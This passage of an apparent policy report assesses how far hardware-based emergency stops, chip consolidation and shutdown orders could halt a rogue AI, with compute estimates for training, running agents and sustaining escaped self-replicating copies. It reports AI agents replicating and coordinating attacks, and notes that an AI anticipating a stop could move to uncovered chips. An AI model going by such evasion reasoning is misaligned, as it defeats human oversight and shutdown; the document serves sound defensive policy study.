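| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 |
| 1 | Never |

The treaty text sets a shorter deadline than this timetable, giving countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. Two years is more believable for the smallest clusters, since Scher and colleagues themselves expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips could become quite difficult to find.

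Governments could pay owners to cooperate by buying their chips or offering cheap electricity at the monitored sites. In the United States, the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. A million H100s, less than 2 percent of the projected stock, would cost $25 billion at $25,000 each. Buying chips therefore makes sense mainly for small clusters and old hardware. Moving chips to the monitored sites costs less than buying them and keeps them useful.

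The draft also covers broken and surplus chips. Each would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage its parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could report a chip as scrapped and then repair or sell it. Governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to prevent this.

The limit of 16 H100e is based on training time. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most that the treaty would allow for training a new model. Someone could still train a model across thousands of small clusters, each below this limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) therefore adds a second limit, which extends the rules to clusters with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this would nearly double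 the cost of such a scheme and require five times as many sites.

These limits do much less to prevent a rogue AI from running as agents. About 20 RTX 5090s can run the large open-weight model Kimi K2.6, and together they have only 8.4 H100e and 640 GB of memory, well within both limits. Four GB300s, which are newer and more capable data-center chips with 288 GB each, would also be exempt. They could run about 230 agents at the rate Artificial Analysis measured on a 72-chip rack, though a group this small would probably do worse.

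A lower limit would cover more owners and be harder to enforce. In an emergency involving agents, the treaty would help mainly because officials would know where the large clusters were and could shut them down quickly. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could also install kill switches in each other's monitored clusters. They mention this as a way to deter a country from leaving the treaty, but the switches could also be used in an emergency.

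The main obstacle is political will, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge governments do not yet have for such an agreement. They still consider consolidation the only feasible way to monitor existing chips, short of destroying them all, because the chips' security is so limited. A country could also consolidate the chips on its own territory without a treaty. The United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute, so a US program could reach most of the stock, though foreign governments would have no assurance that it was complete.

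### Comparing the options

The table below starts from the 53 million H100e projected for January 2027, none of it on chips with a working stop. It shows the most each option could reach if it were already in place then, using the ownership and location shares given earlier. The figure for a US-Chinese agreement assumes, for illustration, that small or hidden clusters hold 5 percent of the compute. Only firmware and added hardware raise coverage in the strict sense, because the other options act on buildings rather than chips.

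Most options reach the same large fleets, so adding their percentages would count many chips more than once. Orders to the seven largest owners would reach 78 percent, and firmware on the remaining Nvidia chips outside China would add only 6 to 12 points.

The gain in coverage would also shrink as new chips with a built-in stop came into use. In the earlier fast-growth projection for the end of 2029, coverage was 84 percent and 130 million H100e kept running after a stop. Firmware on 60 percent of the legacy compute would raise coverage to only 88 percent, but it would cut the compute left running by about 31 million H100e.

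| Option | Time to set up | Share that could be stopped | Left running (millions of H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | – | 0% | 53 |
| Firmware on the hyperscalers' Nvidia chips | About 1 year | 44% | 30 |
| Firmware on all Nvidia chips outside China | 1 year or more | 60% | 21 |
| Added hardware in all the hyperscalers' servers | 2–7 years | 71% | 15 |
| Shutdown orders to the hyperscalers | Technically possible now | 71% | 15 |
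| Shutdown orders to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI | Technically possible now | 78% | 12 |
| Monitored sites in the United States only | 120 days to 2 years | 72% | 15 |
| Monitored sites under a US-Chinese agreement | 120 days to 2 years after it takes effect | 95% | 3 |

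## Judging whether a partial stop is still useful

A stop that reached 99 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have left about 200,000 H100e running. That is twice the capacity that Epoch AI gives for Colossus 1 in September 2024, when it was the world's largest AI data center. Whether the remaining compute is enough for a rogue AI depends on what it is trying to do. Training a new frontier model takes hundreds of thousands of H100e, but a copy of an existing model can run on a single server. A partial stop can therefore interrupt a training run, shut down a model at its developer, or slow an AI system that has escaped, but officials could not rely on it to shut down an escaped system.

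### The residual-compute test

No single level of coverage is enough for every emergency. A better test is whether the residual compute that a rogue AI could use is smaller than the amount it needs for its purpose. Suppose the world has T H100e, a stop covers a share c of it, and the AI could get hold of a share u of whatever keeps running. If the AI needs N H100e, the stop succeeds when

u × (1 − c) × T < N

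Coverage therefore has to exceed 1 − N/(uT). If N is larger than uT, the AI would not have enough compute even without a stop.

The least certain term is u, which nobody has measured. Owners guard much of the residual compute, and some of it is in machines too small or too poorly connected for a large model. Setting u to 1 gives the worst case, in which the AI can use everything the stop misses. Even 1 percent is not negligible, because 1 percent of the 53 million H100e projected for January 2027 is 530,000, almost a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

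### How much compute a rogue AI needs

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

The number of chips needed for a training run can be estimated from the number of operations it takes. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and finds that the compute used in frontier runs grows about fivefold a year. If an H100 performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second during training, a quarter of its 8-bit peak, one percent of the end-2025 stock could repeat that run in 58 days. A run five times as large, which the trend implies for a year later, would need about 580,000 H100e for 100 days.

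The sizes of closed models are secret, but these models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones, so the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 can stand in for them when estimating the hardware needed to run copies. Its compressed weights take up 500 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, which leaves about 100 GB for the agents' KV caches after some overhead.

The size of each cache depends on how much text the agent is working with. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* replays real coding sessions with an average input of about 27,000 tokens, but sessions grow past 100,000. At an assumed 70 kilobytes per token, a 100,000-token session takes 7 GB of cache, so one server could run about 14 agents at once. The 200,000 H100e would fill 25,000 such servers and run about 350,000 agents.

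Measured rates give a similar figure for older chips and a much higher one for newer chips. Artificial Analysis, using a different model, found that one H200 could run 1.4 agents. At that rate, 200,000 H100e could run 280,000 agents. The same computing power from GB300s could run 4.6 million. Many of the legacy chips in January 2027 will be Blackwells, so the hardware could probably run more than 350,000 agents. But that estimate assumes that a rogue AI controls every chip and that no owner notices, so the AI would probably run fewer.

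For comparison, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) cites this as an example of how large deployments have become. At 14 agents per server, 10,000 agents need about 5,700 H100e.

The table applies the test to a world with 53 million H100e and shows the coverage a stop would need to make each purpose unachievable.

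| Purpose | Compute needed (H100e) | Coverage if the AI can use all the residual | If it can use 10% | If it can use 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days | 580,000 | 98.9% | 89% | 0% |
| Run 10,000 agents | 5,700 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Run 1,000 agents | 570 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Keep one server running | 8 | 99.99998% | 99.9998% | 99.998% |

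Only the first row contains percentages that a hardware mandate might reach. The required percentages rise as the world's stock grows. In the fast-growth projection for the end of 2029, a stop with 84 percent coverage would leave 130 million H100e running. One percent of those could run more than 2 million agents.

### Halting a frontier training run

A frontier training run usually uses one site or a few, with all the chips working in step. Stopping a large part of the cluster interrupts the run until engineers reorganize it. The stop has to cover most of the cluster, but it doesn't need to cover all of it. If it halted 90 percent of a cluster equivalent to 580,000 H100s, the remaining chips would need 1,000 days to do what the whole cluster could do in 100.

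The developer, or an AI system that had taken over the run, could instead try to continue elsewhere from the last saved version of the model. Preventing this is harder because it depends on uncovered chips around the world. In the table, the coverage needed is 98.9 percent if someone could combine all of those chips, and 89 percent if they could combine a tenth. The lower figure is more realistic, since most of the uncovered chips are scattered among owners who would have to cooperate, and large runs work best on chips with fast links.

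Better training methods would raise the coverage needed. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After one year, the 580,000 H100e would fall to about 190,000 at the slowest rate and 10,000 at the fastest. If a tenth of the hardware the stop missed were usable and the world's stock stayed the same, the coverage needed would rise from 89 percent to 96 or 99.8 percent, respectively. Barnett expects compute limits to fail altogether if a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model.

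A partial stop is therefore best at interrupting the newest and largest runs. It gives much less protection against someone reproducing last year's models.

### Halting a model inside its developer's data centers

The share of the world's AI chips that a stop reaches hardly matters if a misbehaving model is still running only on machines its developer uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. A stop that covered only 15 percent of the world's compute could have halted all of OpenAI's work if it included every chip OpenAI was using.

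Within that share, a stop has to cover almost every chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. If a stop halted 99 percent of them, the remaining 17,000 could still run about 30,000 agents.

The authority also has to know where the model is. Anthropic uses data centers owned by Amazon, SpaceX and the cloud company Fluidstack, among others. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on hardware that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI estimates that including this hardware would add around 25 percent to OpenAI's compute. A stop limited to the machines OpenAI rents would miss the Microsoft hardware. Officials would need a list, drawn up in advance, of every company that holds a copy of the model's weights.

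With such a list, this is the easiest of the four aims. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system as long as it is confined to data centers. Operators can cut the power, so a stop in the chips would mainly be a backup.

Halting the chips would not delete the model. Barnett points out that ordinary training produces many copies of a model, because developers train it on many chips at once and save versions along the way. Nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. The halt would last only as long as the authority could keep those copies from running again.

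### Shrinking a population of escaped copies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, stated that AI systems had resisted shutdown only in certain laboratory settings and that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. That assessment was soon out of date. Crawley and Tanaka cite a May 2026 paper that found language models can hack computers and replicate themselves without human help. They also describe how the agents in the Hugging Face incident used a message board inside OpenAI's systems to share vulnerabilities and coordinate their attacks.

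Drawing on 2024 work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, Barnett describes future systems that could acquire compute, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Some of these systems might spread widely without being able to cause a catastrophe. A system capable of causing one would be extraordinarily difficult to shut down.

If escaped copies were spread across the world's chips in proportion to computing power, a stop with 84 percent coverage would halt 84 percent of them. Crawley and Tanaka's model helps to show whether the surviving population might then grow or shrink. In each period, a fraction μ of the agents disappears because someone finds them or they lose access to their hardware. The rest try to add new agents and, if they succeed, add κ for each existing one. The population grows if the chance of success is higher than μ/κ, the break-even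 chance, and shrinks if it is lower.

When agents work separately, each agent's chance of success does not depend on how many there are. A population that was growing before the stop will keep growing after it, however few agents survive, as long as conditions stay the same. The stop only sets the population back, by 2.6 doublings for an 84 percent cut and 6.6 for a 99 percent cut. If the population doubled every week, a rate chosen for illustration, those cuts would delay it by about two and a half weeks and six and a half weeks.

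When agents cooperate, a larger group is more likely to succeed, and a population can become too small to sustain itself. Suppose a group of m agents succeeds with chance p, the break-even chance is q, and β measures how much a larger group helps. The population then grows only if it is larger than

m × ((1 − p) / (1 − q))<sup>1/β</sup>

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 percent of the time, the break-even chance is 20 percent and β is 0.035. The population dies out if it falls below 16 × (0.9/0.8)<sup>28.6</sup>, or about 463 agents. A stop that cut a population of 10,000 by more than 95.4 percent would therefore be enough, without anyone having to find all the remaining agents. An 84 percent cut would leave 1,600 agents, and the population could grow back. With a million agents at the start, the cut would have to exceed 99.95 percent.

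This is the best theoretical case for a partial stop, but the numbers are illustrative. Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy model and do not know whether any real population is near such a threshold. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling β lowers the threshold from 463 agents to 86. If 16 agents could succeed 20 percent of the time, even a group that small would not decline.

### Ending it altogether

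To be certain of ending a rogue AI, officials would have to stop every machine running a copy and keep every stored copy from being started again. One server with eight H100s, or about 20 gaming cards, is enough to run Kimi K2.6. No mandate could come close to the 99.99998 percent coverage in the table, especially since gaming cards are not counted in the 53 million H100e.

Even a stop that reached every chip would not erase stored copies of AI models. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary drive. A stored copy could run again once it was loaded onto a working chip.

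More drastic measures might fail too. Barnett describes a 2025 RAND report by Michael Vermeer that explored setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground, or shutting down the global internet. Barnett doubts these would be enough, partly because some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on a 2025 exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread widely. This is opinion, not measurement, but it is consistent with the estimates of how much hardware a stop would reach. If a stop helped end a rogue AI, it would probably do so by weakening the AI enough for other measures to succeed.

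### Why average coverage can mislead

A partial stop's usefulness in an emergency depends on the share of the rogue AI's compute that is on covered chips. That share can be far above or below the world average.

Coverage would often be higher if the AI were still at a large developer, because the biggest data centers fill up with new chips. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, went from no working compute in June 2025 to about 510,000 H100e in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. If every chip sold from June 2025 had contained a stop and the site had installed only those chips, coverage there would have been 100 percent after eleven months, compared with about 57 percent worldwide at 2.5-fold growth in sales. Soon after taking effect, a mandate could therefore be useful against a model running at a new site.

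A stop would reach less of a rogue AI than worldwide coverage suggests if the AI had moved to uncovered chips. With 84 percent coverage worldwide, a stop would halt only 10 percent of the AI's compute if the other nine-tenths were on uncovered chips. An AI that expected a stop would have a reason to move before anyone used it, so the worldwide figure probably overstates what a stop would do against a capable AI with time to prepare.

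After a first stop, the surviving copies would all be on uncovered chips, so halting the covered chips again would not affect them. But if officials could quickly halt any covered chip the AI spread to, they could still confine it to the uncovered 16 percent. Officials might therefore do better to leave most covered chips running and halt only those where they find a copy. This would require detecting intrusions quickly, which is much harder than switching off everything at once.

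### The Montreal Protocol comparison

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes is more hopeful about partial coverage. Gomes calls legacy chips "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one" because their share shrinks as new chips spread, and compares the transition to the one under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs. Gomes also compares hardware rules to door locks, which are worth having even though they do not prevent every burglary.

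Ozone damage grows roughly in proportion to total emissions, whereas a rogue AI may need only a certain minimum amount of compute. Halting 90 percent of the world's chips would not stop an AI system that can carry out its plan on 1 percent.

Unlike CFCs, a rogue AI may also be able to make more of itself. If its surviving copies can do this, a small remnant can become a large population again. The danger from a surviving copy therefore depends on whether it can spread, as it does with an infected animal.

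The comparison holds up better for the rules Gomes actually proposes. They would require new chips to keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and check in regularly with an authority. Such rules are useful in proportion to how much activity they cover, so a record of 90 percent of large training runs is still worth having.

Gomes's focus on new chips also makes sense for frontier training. The largest training runs move to new sites with new hardware, so an emergency stop built into new chips would cover most of them well before the old chips wore out. It doesn't work for escaped copies of a model, because a finished model can keep running on old chips that nobody would choose for training a new one.

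### Slowing the AI and buying time

A partial stop can be worth using even if it doesn't end a rogue AI. With less hardware, the AI takes longer to do the same work, and Ma and colleagues point out that this gives people time to investigate. If a stop removed 84 percent of the compute a rogue AI was using, a one-day task would take about six days, and if it removed 99 percent, the task would take 100 days. Such a delay could be decisive if the AI was finding new vulnerabilities faster than people could repair them.

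The delay is this long only if compute is the AI's main constraint. A rogue AI with 10,000 agents needs about 5,700 H100e, and an 84 percent stop would leave 8.5 million of the 53 million H100e running. If the AI could move its work to those chips, it might lose only the time needed to move. Tasks spent mostly waiting, such as for a person to answer a message, would not slow down much either. The stop is more useful against an AI that depends on a very large number of agents, because it would have trouble replacing them.

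A stop should also leave investigators less to search, since they could ignore every chip they knew had halted. But the work depends more on the number of sites than on computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the seven largest owners keep their 41 million H100e at sites averaging 100,000 H100e, and that everyone else keeps 12 million at sites averaging 1,000. The large owners then have about 410 sites and the others 12,000. Shutting down the large owners' sites would remove 77 percent of the compute but only 3 percent of the places to search. Officials would also have had the most help from owners at those large sites.

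The search might still get easier because, after a large stop, legitimate users would compete for the remaining chips, and owners would have more reason to check who was using theirs. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest that officials could also use the time gained to have cloud companies, banks and online work platforms verify more strictly that their customers are real people. This would make it harder for an AI system to gather resources.

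A stop reduces the number of machines available for new copies, and a search increases the share of existing copies that disappear. Both raise the break-even chance of success in Crawley and Tanaka's model. If that chance rose from 20 to 30 percent in their example, the smallest population that could sustain itself would rise from 463 agents to about 21,000. A population of 10,000 that had been growing would then start to shrink, even if the stop had halted none of its agents.

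A general stop could also have the opposite effect if it shut down the AI systems that defenders used for the search, because more copies would escape notice. If the break-even chance fell to 15 percent as a result, the threshold would drop to about 80 agents, and a remnant that would otherwise have died out could recover.
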